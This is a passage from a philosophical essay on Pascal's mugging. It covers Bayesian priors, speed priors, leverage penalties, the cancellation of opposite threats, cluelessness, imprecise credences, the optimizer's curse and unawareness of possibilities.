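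Karnofsky treats the value of an action in the same way. Suppose that life experience gives the agent a prior in the shape of a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that most actions have a value between −1 and 1. Somebody then estimates that a particular action is worth x, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of s. Bayes's theorem gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance:

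adjusted value = (0 × 1 + x × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = x/(1 + s²)

The mugger's figure is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2x, so Karnofsky sets s equal to x. The adjusted value is then x/(1 + x²), or just under 1/x. The last column below shows what happens if the error stays at 1 instead:

| Claimed value x | Adjusted value if the error is x | Adjusted value if the error is 1 |
|---|---|---|
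| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 500,000 |

In the middle column, larger threats count for less than smaller ones, so a threat against 100 people should move the agent less than a threat against one. Karnofsky thinks this is right. Under the leverage penalty, the number of people threatened makes no difference, but under this adjustment a larger number weakens the mugger's threat.

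The result holds only if the error s grows at least as fast as the square root of the claimed value x. Otherwise, the adjusted value still increases without limit. It is fair to assume that the error grows this way when a mugger offers no grounds for his figure. The bell curve is harder to defend, because it puts the chance that an action is really worth 1,000 or more at less than 1 in 10²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. A prior based on program length gives far more weight to extreme values, since a short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so an agent that starts with that prior can't assume Karnofsky's result holds.

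The bell curve also discounts good evidence too heavily. Suppose a careful study puts the value of an action at 1,000, with an error of 100. The formula reduces this to 1,000 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.1, because the curve makes an error of ten standard deviations far more likely than a true value of 1,000. Karnofsky also allows a log-normal prior, where the logarithm of the value follows the bell curve. If the typical action is worth 1 and the study is accurate to about ten per cent, its estimate of 1,000 falls only to about 940. If the error in a claim's logarithm is as large as the logarithm itself, the adjusted value never exceeds 2.3, so this version still stops the mugger. But its tail is also thinner than a program-length prior's. Karnofsky concedes that priors are hard to justify formally, and says he trusts his intuitions about such cases more than the framework.

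### Dividing by running time

The program-length prior favours the mugger because it ignores how much work a program does. A speed prior takes this into account. In its simplest form, a program that is k bits long and runs for t steps gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ/t. (The weights need rescaling to add up to 1, but this multiplies them all by the same number.)

Suppose that victims have to be computed, and that no single step can produce more than c units of harm. A program that runs for t steps then produces a harm of at most c × t, and its contribution to the expected harm is limited:

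weight × harm ≤ (2⁻ᵏ/t) × (c × t) = c × 2⁻ᵏ

The terms 2⁻ᵏ add up to at most 1, so the total is at most c before rescaling. The sum converges in any order, even though the harms have no upper limit.

De Blanc's proof that the sum diverges assumed that a program could calculate, from any hypothesis's description, a positive lower limit on that hypothesis's credence. A speed prior does not satisfy that assumption. Under a speed prior, such a calculation would also put an upper limit on how long each program could run before stopping. Waiting that long would then show whether the program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this.

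But harm may not require computation in proportion to its size. A program can write a 1 followed by a million zeros in about a million steps. If an agent cares about a score on a screen, its utility can therefore grow exponentially with running time, and the sum can diverge again. This applies to de Blanc's agents, whose utility depends on what they perceive. The bound also fails for an agent that cares about people it will never perceive, if its hypotheses are programs that only predict its own observations. Such a program can produce the mugger's speech without simulating any of his victims.

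A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* raised another case, in which a small computation flips a sign in other computations, with enormous effects. The bound holds if the hypothesis includes those other computations, because their running time then counts. Otherwise, the harm can exceed the bound by any amount.

The other question is whether a speed prior is a sensible way to form beliefs. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky called penalties for time and memory a "hack" and asked whether explanations that need more computation are really less likely to be true. Such a prior might favour the view that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, which would take less work to compute. If a real universe needs 10⁸⁰ times as many steps, the speed prior penalises it as much as it would 266 extra bits of program length. The backdrop is therefore more probable under this prior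 if describing it takes fewer than 266 extra bits, about the length of a 33-character message. Observation helps with the leverage penalty but not here, because the backdrop would look exactly like real galaxies.

### The argument from hypothetical updates

All of these priors can be so small that no evidence could overcome them. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, for five dollars. The agent refuses because its prior probability of having that much influence is one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears open the sky and shows himself at a keyboard in the universe above. The agent now believes he has powers, but it still doesn't believe his offer, because that would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than any human brain could receive. Yudkowsky calls such an agent a Muggle, after the people without magic in Harry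 Potter.

The Muggle later rejects a simple theory of dark energy that fits all the telescope data, because it implies that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants. That would give people alive today more influence than the prior allows them to believe in.

According to the argument from hypothetical updates, this stubbornness is a reason to pay the mugger now, before he has offered any evidence. A reasonable person who saw the sky open would take him seriously. But no experience could favour his story by more than some finite factor, which Yudkowsky puts at 10 to the power 10²⁶ at most. (His assumptions, a century of experience at a million bits a second with a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit, give a smaller factor of about 10 to the power 4 × 10¹⁶.) By Bayes's theorem, if that experience would be enough to convince the person, their credence in the story now can't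 be much less than one divided by that factor. Even a credence that small, multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, makes five dollars a trivial price.

Daniel Kokotajlo's version compares the mugger's story with a specific alternative. The mugger takes his victim through a portal, and they spend several days saving 10^10^10^10 lives, just as he promised. (Each exponent applies to everything after it.) The alternative is that the victim is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that random motions of matter have assembled by chance, complete with false memories of the adventure. Let T be the mugger's story, B the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and E the adventure. If somebody who has experienced E would consider T more likely than B, then:

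P(T) × P(E given T) > P(B) × P(E given B)

For days of adventures (E) to make the mugger's story (T) more likely than being a Boltzmann brain (B), P(T) must be greater than P(B) × P(E given B), because P(E given T) is at most 1. Kokotajlo's rough estimates are e^(−10⁶⁶) for P(B) and 2^(−10¹²) for P(E given B). Their product is still enormously larger than 1 in 10^10^10^10. Anyone whose credence in the mugger is as low as the leverage penalty requires would therefore still think, after days of adventures, that they were more likely to be a Boltzmann brain than to have met an honest mugger.

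A defender of the leverage penalty can accept this. In a world with 3↑↑↑3 people, those who hallucinate having power over all the rest would vastly outnumber those who really have it. Evidence could also change what the agent does, even while it still disbelieves the mugger. If the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely on the mugger's story, the agent's credence rises to a billion in 3↑↑↑3, and paying saves a billion lives in expectation. An agent with a speed prior responds similarly where the prior's bound on harm holds. One using Karnofsky's bell curve does not, because the curve shrinks even a precise measurement if the value is extreme enough. Yudkowsky found the leverage version "overly clever", because the agent hands over the money while remaining practically certain that it will do no good. He still thought a combined penalty for leverage and complexity was the best candidate,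 though he called the problem "wide-open".

Yudkowsky prefers to reply that the imagined evidence has no bearing on today's credence. His example is a mathematician who gives a theorem a probability of 50%, then sees a lemma that makes a proof obvious and raises the probability to 91%. The axioms implied the theorem all along, but the mathematician hadn't worked that out. In the same way, a person who saw the sky open should conclude that their original prior was badly mistaken and revise it by more than Bayes's theorem allows. But the mugger has to produce the evidence, not just ask someone to imagine it.

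Yudkowsky admits that this makes the agent incoherent by Bayesian standards, but defends the incoherence as a consequence of limited computing power. The defence is only partly convincing because the agent, unlike the mathematician who can't foresee the lemma, already knows how it would react to the sky opening. If the agent also thinks that reaction would be correct, it is hard to see why this shouldn't affect its credence now.

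However, the argument cannot establish the same minimum credence, however small, for the claim that the mugger will save exactly N people, for every N. These claims are mutually exclusive and there are infinitely many of them, so the credences would add up to more than 1. Yudkowsky makes a similar point against the claim that human fallibility sets a minimum for every credence. The mugger can answer by restricting himself to numbers with short descriptions, such as 3↑↑↑3.

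Even then, a gap in the sky or a trip through a portal would be evidence that the mugger has extraordinary powers, but not that he can save 3↑↑↑3 people. A mugger who could save only a million might perform the same miracles, and nobody can count 3↑↑↑3 people in a lifetime. A person could therefore come to believe that the portal is real, think this far more likely than being a Boltzmann brain, and still have almost no credence that the mugger can save that many people. The inequality would then set a minimum credence for his having strange powers, but no minimum for his saving that many lives.

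This answer doesn't work for the theory of dark energy, because the number in that case follows from equations that the data support. An agent with a leverage penalty could accept the equations but conclude that something will prevent all those descendants from existing, or that their existence doesn't depend on anyone alive today. It would have to keep one of these conclusions even if everything else it knew about physics and history counted against both.

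## Do threats that demand opposite actions cancel out?

An agent that can't justify a small enough credence in the stranger's threat can still argue that paying him might be just as dangerous as refusing. If a power that punishes payment is exactly as likely as one that punishes refusal, and threatens the same harm, the two expected harms are equal. The only remaining difference is the 10 units the agent loses by paying, so it should refuse. This argument, called cancellation, requires neither a bounded utility function nor a special prior. It is based on one of the most common objections to Pascal's wager.

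### From rival gods to the anti-mugger

Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager by remarking that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* shows that this does not yet excuse the unbeliever. A god who saves only Muslims gives Islam an infinite expected utility too, so the wager no longer singles out Christianity, but unbelief still has only a finite value. Adding a generous god who saves everybody makes the value of unbelief infinite as well. A Christian can answer that Christians are saved if either the generous god or the Christian one exists, while unbelievers are saved only if the generous one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar defence, which holds that choosing any religion is better than choosing none and compares the undecided person to Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good bales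 of hay.

The unbeliever therefore needs a god who saves only unbelievers. Duncan reports that Leslie Stephen brought this god into the debate in 1898, though David Hume had already suggested that a god who took offence at human folly would favour only philosophical sceptics. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky calls the god who saves only unbelievers "Professor God". If this god's reward is infinite, any credence in him above zero gives unbelief infinite expected utility, so it ties with belief in the wager.

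Duncan thinks this tie is too easy to reach. If the prize is infinite, a lottery ticket that almost always wins has the same expected utility as one that almost always loses, but it would be absurd not to care which one you got. Decision theory can avoid this result by adding a rule that breaks ties in favour of the more probable prize, or by replacing infinity with an enormous finite number. Either way, the probabilities matter again, and the sceptics' objection works only if their god is at least as probable as the Christian one.

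Hiller and Hasan apply the objection to the mugger. In their version, as Pascal reaches for his wallet, a stranger asks how he knows that the other people in the alley are working with the mugger. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for keeping his wallet. The equivalent for threats is an anti-mugger, an unseen power that punishes anyone who pays. Hiller and Hasan say the mugger's trick is to make Pascal consider one remote possibility but not its counterpart. Once Pascal notices that the unlikely rewards for refusing are collectively worth as much as the unlikely rewards for paying, he can ignore both.

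### The reversal test

The same idea gives a quick check, called the reversal test, on any argument from a speculative threat. If the argument would be no worse with the opposite action in place of the one it recommends, it gives no reason to prefer either action. (This is unrelated to the test of the same name for status quo bias.) Diderot's remark is a version of this test applied to religions. The idea that typing QWERTYUIOP causes suffering outside our universe also fails the test.

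A finite agent can use the test without checking every threat, because one swap deals with a whole family of them. The test also doesn't cancel ordinary small risks. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal agrees that the emissions from a single car journey have a slight chance of making the world worse and a slight chance of making it better. Harm is more likely, so he should count it. The mugger then objects that Pascal might be knocked out in ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or ten seconds plus two quadrillionths, and so on, and that each of these chances is as tiny as the ones he ignores. But stepping back makes each of these chances smaller and none larger, so they aren't offset, and Pascal steps back.

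Risks that people have studied are harder to classify. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies on research into threats to humanity's survival. Hiller and Hasan say their reply works against him only where the tiny risks to future people have symmetrical counterparts, and they think at least some do.

The test can show that a particular argument is worthless, but not that the agent's credences in the two threats are equal, because something outside the argument might slightly favour one of them.

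### How close the match must be

A slight difference in credence between opposite threats can make obeying the better choice if the threatened harms are large enough. Suppose that in the running example the opposite threat has 99.9% of the first threat's credence. The expected harm is then 1,000 units from refusing and 999 from obeying. This difference of 1 unit is less than the 10 units the agent loses by obeying, so the agent should refuse. If both threatened harms rise from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ units, the difference grows to 100 units and the agent should obey.

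| Harm threatened by each side | Net expected harm of refusing, with a 99.9% match | Match needed to make refusing better |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | above 99% |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | above 99.99% |
| 10²⁰ | 100,000 | above 99.99999% |

Duncan shows that if H is the value of salvation and f is the net worldly loss from believing, Christianity is the better bet whenever the Christian god's probability exceeds the sceptics' god's by more than f/H. In the running example, f/H is 10/10¹⁵, or 10⁻¹⁴. As H grows, f/H approaches zero, so almost any difference in probability is enough to decide the wager. Even if both gods almost certainly don't exist, a probability of 0.00002 for the Christian god and 0.00001 for the sceptics' god would make Christianity far better.

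The harms have to match too. An anti-mugger who threatens a tenth of the harm needs ten times the credence.

### What could break the symmetry

The obvious difference between the mugger's threat and its reverse is that he made only the first. Hiller and Hasan reply that his testimony shouldn't make Pascal think the threat any more likely, because someone with superpowers would have little need to rob him.

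This lowers the credence in the mugger's powers, but it doesn't restore the symmetry. If he has no powers, the agent can weigh silent beings that would punish refusal against silent beings that would punish payment, and the mugger's speech seems to give it little evidence about either. If he does have powers, the agent has to weigh the possibility that he is honest against the possibility that he asks for money and then hurts the people who give it to him, which is a much odder way to behave. These two possibilities therefore don't fully cancel, and the difference favours paying.

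An agent could answer that the silent powers are more likely to punish giving in to the mugger than refusing. A power that dislikes extortion and punishes people who give in to it seems a little more natural than one that punishes people for standing up to strangers. That may be right, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether this outweighs the mugger's testimony, which favors giving in.

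Comparing the threats' simplicity doesn't help either. "Harm them if they pay" and "harm them unless they pay" look equally simple in English, but either one may take an extra bit to express, depending on the programming language, and that bit halves its prior. If "harm them if they pay" has half the credence of "harm them unless they pay", the net expected harm of refusing is 500 units and the agent should pay. If the proportions are reversed, it should refuse by an even wider margin. The agent's decision would then depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

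Some schemes are also much more prominent than others. Billions of people have believed in gods who reward worship, but hardly anyone has believed in a god who rewards doubt. Duncan accepts that scripture gives the Christian god an advantage, but he considers scripture extremely weak evidence. He points out, among other things, that the Gospels contradict one another in places and that non-eyewitnesses wrote them decades after the events.

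Duncan looks for a moral advantage for the sceptics' god to offset the advantage of the god who rewards believers. A perfectly good god would not deny people salvation for innocent beliefs, so any god who saves only one group is very improbable, well under 1%. But the wager is addressed to people who lack sufficient evidence for God. A god who had left them without it would act less outrageously by rewarding those who respected the lack of evidence than by rewarding those who believed anyway. This makes the sceptics' god slightly less implausible. Duncan says that nobody can estimate the two gods' probabilities finely enough to find a difference of, say, 0.001%, though he doesn't claim that the two advantages are equal. The running example requires precision a billion times finer than that.

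Prominence without scripture is even weaker evidence. A scheme's prominence supports it only to the extent that people would be less likely to talk about it if it were false. But people also repeat stories because they are frightening or because they benefit the teller, and people have the same reasons to repeat false stories. The schemes that come to an agent's mind are therefore a biased sample of all possible schemes.

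### Can a finite agent know which way the remainder points?

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about the distant effects of ordinary actions. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have almost no idea what their actions will lead to in the long run, and that this undermines consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Greaves illustrates the worry in *Cluelessness* (2016) with somebody who helps an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and then other people they meet, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

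Greaves agrees that these effects won't cancel. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the others, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number. A million effects leave a remainder of about 800 units on average, in one direction or the other. For the same reason, slightly mismatched threats are unlikely to average out over a long list. If each opposed pair leaves a small remainder in a random direction, adding more pairs with remainders of the same size tends to make the total larger.

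Opposing effects can cancel in expectation even though the actual effects don't. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves concludes that an agent should give both stories the same credence, in which case they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

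Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells an agent to give equal credence to possibilities when it has no more evidence for one than for another. Applied without restriction, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that a book's cover has a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into red and not red, the principle gives red a credence of ½, but if you divide them into ten possible colours, it gives red 1/10. Greaves replies that a restricted version must be right, even though nobody has worked out exactly what the restrictions are. Without one, she says, patients would have no grounds for believing the results of medical trials, because the standard analysis starts from a prior that favours no result. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, argues more modestly that the principle has no independent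 defence but practical reasoning can't do without it. According to *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an agent doesn't need the principle, because baseless speculation gives the agent no reason to revise its estimate.

Greaves contrasts these "simple" cases with "complex" ones, in which the agent has real reasons on both sides, of different kinds, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that the world has too many people and serious arguments that it has too few. No one can turn one set of arguments into the other by swapping a word. Equal credence isn't the automatic answer here, since inconclusive arguments for and against a claim don't make it 50% likely. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*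 (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.)

If the distinction holds, it applies differently to imagined and asserted threats. A purely imagined threat is usually a simple case. The agent has no evidence about a demon that punishes people for eating breakfast, and a demon that punishes them for skipping it is an exact counterpart, so the two cancel and the agent can eat. This works for any finite collection of such pairs, but if the list is endless and the harms have no upper limit, the total can still depend on the order in which they are added. An asserted threat is more like the bed nets. The mugger's testimony is a reason to pay, the possibility that a powerful being might dislike extortion is a reason to refuse, and there is no common scale for comparing them. A finite agent doesn't know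 whether paying is better on balance, and more thinking probably wouldn't settle the question.

### When the credences are indeterminate

It is tempting to treat this ignorance as another form of cancellation, but an agent that can't compare two credences isn't in the same position as an agent that has compared them and found them equal. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, ask how likely it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Most people couldn't give a precise figure, and might not even know whether it was above or below ½. Some philosophers represent this state of mind with an imprecise credence, which is either a range of numbers or, as Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, prefers, a set of probability functions. (Elga's own view, as his title indicates, is that rational credences are precise.)

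Suppose that in the running example, with harms of 10¹⁵ units, the agent's credence in the opposite threat is indeterminate between half and one and a half times its credence in the mugger's. The comparison becomes:

| Credence in the opposite threat | Advantage of obeying |
|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10⁻¹² | +490 |
| 10⁻¹² | −10 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | −510 |

An agent with exactly equal credences is in the middle row, and the 10 units it would lose by obeying are a decisive reason to refuse. For an agent with the whole range of credences, that loss doesn't settle whether to obey, because even if it were 100 units, the advantage of obeying would still run from +400 to −600.

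Greaves considers three rules for choosing when the probability functions in an agent's set disagree:

- On the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some other act is better according to every function in the set. Both paying and refusing are then permissible.
- On the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no other act is better according to any function in the set. Neither paying nor refusing is then permissible.
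- On the supervaluational rule, an act is definitely permissible or impermissible only if all the functions agree about it. It is then indeterminate whether the agent may refuse.

Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best explains the unease people feel about complex cases. But only the liberal rule clearly allows the agent to ignore the mugger, and it also allows paying him.

The debate about imprecise credences in Pascal's wager has mostly been about whether the range may include zero. Hájek argued in 2000 that the wager fails if zero is allowed, since an infinite reward multiplied by zero is zero. Duncan, in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, calls such a credence dogmatic. *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities* also rejects zero as a lower limit, and Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, rejects it if God's existence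 is contingent.

This dispute matters less for finite threats. Suppose an agent's credence in a threat spans every value from 0 to 1/100, excluding 0 itself. An infinite punishment outweighs the cost of obeying at every value in that range. But for any finite punishment, however large, some values are small enough to favour refusing. So with a finite threat, the values never all favour obeying, even if the agent leaves out anti-muggers. They won't all favour refusing either, unless the threatened harm is very small.

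Duncan would treat an imprecise credence as a further layer of uncertainty, and argues that belief in God is then the better option in a wide range of cases. One way to do this is to average over the range. For a range from 0 to 1/100, a plain average gives a credence of 1/200, and the agent again has reason to pay the mugger. Greaves mentions a simpler way to get a verdict, in which the agent picks one precise credence however it likes. But if the stakes are vast, an arbitrary choice in the fourteenth decimal place will decide whether the agent pays.

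Although the liberal rule permits an agent to refuse, it also permits a series of payments that leaves the agent worse off. Suppose one stranger demands 10 units in the morning, and another offers in the afternoon to undo the effect of that payment for 10 more. Each payment is the better choice under at least one probability function in the agent's set, so the rule permits both when the agent considers them separately. An agent that makes both payments has lost 20 units and faces the same threats as before.

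Most people handle complex cases without any theory. Greaves points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also involves strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and that people who freeze at every such choice seem unwell rather than wise. Walking away from the mugger would be just as reasonable as making one of these choices. But people usually choose a job based on the consequences they can foresee, and the mugger argues that those are trivial next to the ones they can't. An agent that wants to refuse every time still needs a reason to base its decision on the 10 units it is sure to lose by complying, and its imprecise credences don't provide one.

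## What goes wrong when only the threats that come to mind are counted?

Even if an agent can't assume that opposite threats cancel, it can still question the calculation that favored paying. That calculation covered only one threat, or perhaps a handful, from an endless list. The result is a partial sum, an expected utility computed from only some of the relevant hypotheses. According to the partial-sum argument, this isn't an estimate of the full expected utility. The missing threats could easily reverse it, and the included ones were counted only because somebody told a frightening story or wanted money.

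This argument needs weaker assumptions than cancellation does. The agent only has to show that its partial sum carries no information about which act is better. Opposite threats don't have to match exactly, and the full sum doesn't have to be zero or even exist.

### Ten threats

Suppose that ten punishment schemes come to an agent's mind while it considers some act. Each is worth 1,000 units in expectation, like the stranger's threat in the running example, and is equally likely to demand the act or to forbid it. The act costs 10 units. Suppose also that the demands balance over the whole list, so the true advantage of obeying is −10. The agent doesn't know this, and adds up the ten schemes it has:

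| Schemes that demand the act | Chance | Computed advantage of obeying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9,990 |
| 9 | 1.0% | 7,990 |
| 8 | 4.4% | 5,990 |
| 7 | 11.7% | 3,990 |
| 6 | 20.5% | 1,990 |
| 5 | 24.6% | −10 |
| 4 or fewer | 37.7% | −2,010 or lower |

Demands and prohibitions tie in about 25% of cases, and the agent correctly refuses because of the cost. In about 38% it also refuses, but only because it happened to think of more prohibitions than demands. In the other 38% it pays 10 units for nothing, expecting to gain about 3,250 units on average.

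Thinking of more threats doesn't help, since the mismatches don't average out over a longer list. With 100 schemes the agent pays 46% of the time. With 10,000 schemes it pays 49.6% of the time, so after a thousand times as much work its decision is close to a coin toss. (This assumes that the later schemes carry as much weight as the first ten.)

If a mugger chooses all ten schemes, he mentions only those that punish refusal, so the computed advantage of paying is 9,990 units every time. Chance would produce that result once in 1,024 tries. An agent that mistook his selection for a random draw would also misjudge the rest of the list. Suppose it knows that either 60% of all schemes demand payment or 60% forbid it. Ten demands in a row from a random draw would favour the first possibility by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. But the mugger could find ten suitable schemes on either list, so his ten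 demands should not change the odds.

Storytellers also favour some threats over others, though less consistently than muggers do. Hardly anyone would repeat a story about a demon who punishes people for skipping breakfast, because most listeners eat breakfast anyway. The threats in circulation therefore probably lean towards burdensome demands, whether or not the full list of possible threats does.

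Because of how the ten threats were selected, the agent can't treat them as a guide to all the others. This doesn't lower the 1,000 units that the agent has already assigned to any single threat.

### Privileging the hypothesis

Yudkowsky called a related mistake "privileging the hypothesis." In his example, the police in a town of a million people have no clues to a murder, and a detective suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass. Snodgrass could have done it, but the detective has no more reason to name him than anyone else in town. Even discussing him does harm, because people tend to look for evidence that fits the suspect they have in mind. If three detectives each name a personal enemy and a witness then reports a brown-haired killer, the only one of the three enemies with brown hair looks guilty, although the town must have many thousands of brown-haired residents.

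Most of the evidence in an investigation is needed to narrow the possibilities to a few candidates. If one box in a billion contains a diamond, it takes about 27 bits of evidence to narrow the search to ten boxes, and fewer than four more to pick the right one. Someone who starts with a particular hypothesis, without evidence for singling it out, has skipped the first and larger step. Yudkowsky therefore requires evidence that points to a particular hypothesis before singling it out, and more evidence for more complicated hypotheses. An imagined punishing power has no such evidence behind it, so it should be treated like any other possibility that lacks evidence.

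The correction alone doesn't answer the mugger. The police can drop Snodgrass because a one-in-a-million chance of guilt doesn't justify an arrest, but the mugger has already conceded that his story is wildly improbable and relies on the size of the harm. Suppose the detective likewise argued that arresting Snodgrass would prevent more murders if he is guilty. The same is true of every other resident, and the police can't arrest them all. The detective has counted the benefit of acting on one hypothesis and left out 999,999 others that favor arresting someone else.

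When a mugger makes a threat, his words are at least some evidence for it. They are a little like an anonymous letter accusing Snodgrass, which would be a reason to investigate him, but a weak one if Snodgrass's business rival wrote it.

### Picking out the worst threat

Selection can distort a calculation even if the agent assesses every threat on its list impartially. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates are unbiased, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is still 0.85 on average, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that much. Ben-Haim (2020) points out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that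 the expected disappointment is zero for an option chosen in advance but positive for the one chosen because it looked best.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, it falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 for the first figure because of a simulation error.) The disappointment grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for thirty options.

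Errors about speculative threats are much larger than this, because an agent guessing at a tiny credence can be wrong by several powers of ten. Suppose that thirty threats each involve a harm of 10¹⁵ units and deserve a credence of 10⁻¹⁸. The agent's guesses err in both directions, with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. The most alarming of the thirty will then typically look about a million times more likely than it should. The agent gives it a credence of 10⁻¹², the figure in the running example, and computes an expected harm of 1,000 units instead of the correct 0.001.

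Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this with an adjustment like Karnofsky's, in which the decision-maker combines each estimate with a prior and ranks the options by the results. In the example, an agent that knew all thirty threats deserved the same 10⁻¹⁸ would lower its estimate for the alarming one all the way back to that figure.

A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that the curse needn't lead to bad decisions, since the option that looks best may be the best even if it is worth less than it seems. But bad decisions become more likely when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose an agent knows that an ordinary precaution is worth 5 units. Ten speculative precautions are worth nothing, but the agent's estimates of their value have a standard error of 10. There is a 97.5% chance that at least one of the ten will look better than the ordinary precaution,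 so an agent that doesn't correct for the curse will nearly always choose a worthless precaution.

The correction also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the credences that the thirty threats deserve have a median of 10⁻¹⁸ and vary as widely as the errors in the agent's guesses. Smith and Winkler's method then lowers the median estimate for the alarming threat only from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵. But expected utility depends on the mean, which is much higher because it includes a small chance that the threat deserves a far larger credence. The mean is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which makes the expected harm about 150,000 units. An agent with this prior would have more reason to pay after the correction than before it.

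### Threats that nobody has thought of

An agent can correct for how it picked among thirty threats, but not for threats it has never conceived of. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. Unawareness therefore includes momentary lapses as well as things for which people lack the concepts, as early industrialists lacked the idea of a global greenhouse effect. Unawareness differs from low credence because an agent with a credence of 10⁻¹² in a scheme has considered it, while an agent unaware of the scheme has not assigned it any credence.

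Their main example draws on events in Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and it doesn't occur to her that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. (The real moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other introductions ended badly.)

One way to allow for such gaps is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of", with its own credence. The comparison becomes:

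advantage of obeying = partial sum + c × d

Here c is the credence in the catch-all, and d is the expected difference that obeying would make if the catch-all were true. The partial sum for the mugger's ten schemes was 9,990 units. If c is one in a million and d could be anything between −10¹⁵ and 10¹⁵ units, the catch-all contributes between −10⁹ and 10⁹ units, so the 9,990 units hardly matter.

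Steele and Stefánsson don't think a catch-all can represent unawareness in general. To define "everything else", an agent would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which it doesn't have. Many agents also don't suspect they have left anything out. But Steele and Stefánsson do allow a "subjective" catch-all for possibilities the agent can't specify but thinks it may have missed. This is enough for speculative threats, since anyone who has heard a few can predict that there are more. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, goes further and defends catch-alls against the usual objections. On her view, becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities that were already there.

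If that is right, an agent that thinks of a new threat may have to adjust the value it gives the catch-all. Suppose it previously judged that unspecified threats gave no net reason to obey, so c × d was zero. It then thinks of a scheme worth 1,000 units in favour of obeying. If that scheme was already in the catch-all, the rest of the catch-all must now be worth −1,000 units, and the total is unchanged. An agent that adds 1,000 to the partial sum but leaves the catch-all at zero wrongly raises the total by 1,000.

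The conservationist's case is different because, when she realises that the moth may become a pest, she is applying relevant knowledge to the decision for the first time. She already knew that introduced animals eat things they weren't supposed to eat. She should therefore revise her estimate, and she has no reason to assume that some unimagined benefit offsets the change. Thinking of a demon who punishes people for eating breakfast brings no comparable knowledge to mind.

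DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, would reject the starting value of zero. He is writing about people who want to do what is best for everyone, however distant. They fail to think of many possible consequences and conceive of others too vaguely to evaluate, and he sees no good reason to assume that what they have missed cancels out. He therefore replaces expected value with an "unawareness-inclusive" version, which he argues is too imprecise to rank any strategy above another. By this standard nobody has an impartial reason to pay the mugger, but the argument has the serious drawback that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer giving to a good charity over keeping the money either.

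DiGiovanni makes an exception for local goals, such as treating a headache or choosing a present for an old friend, where the outcome seldom seems to depend on things nobody has thought of. The 10 units the agent would lose by obeying are local in this sense, unlike the mugger's distant victims. The agent could decide based on the local loss alone, but its imprecise credences still don't give it a reason to do so.

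### Every decision rests on a partial sum

Ordinary decisions are incomplete in the same way. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a tenant trying to make ends meet must decide whether to buy a flat or keep renting, and considers only whether the rent will rise. The tenant then realises that the landlord might sell, and later hears talk of higher interest rates. If incompleteness discredits the mugger's calculation, it seems to discredit the tenant's as well. Both calculations also leave out the endless list of threats, which applies to the tenant too because anyone can imagine a power that punishes people for buying flats.

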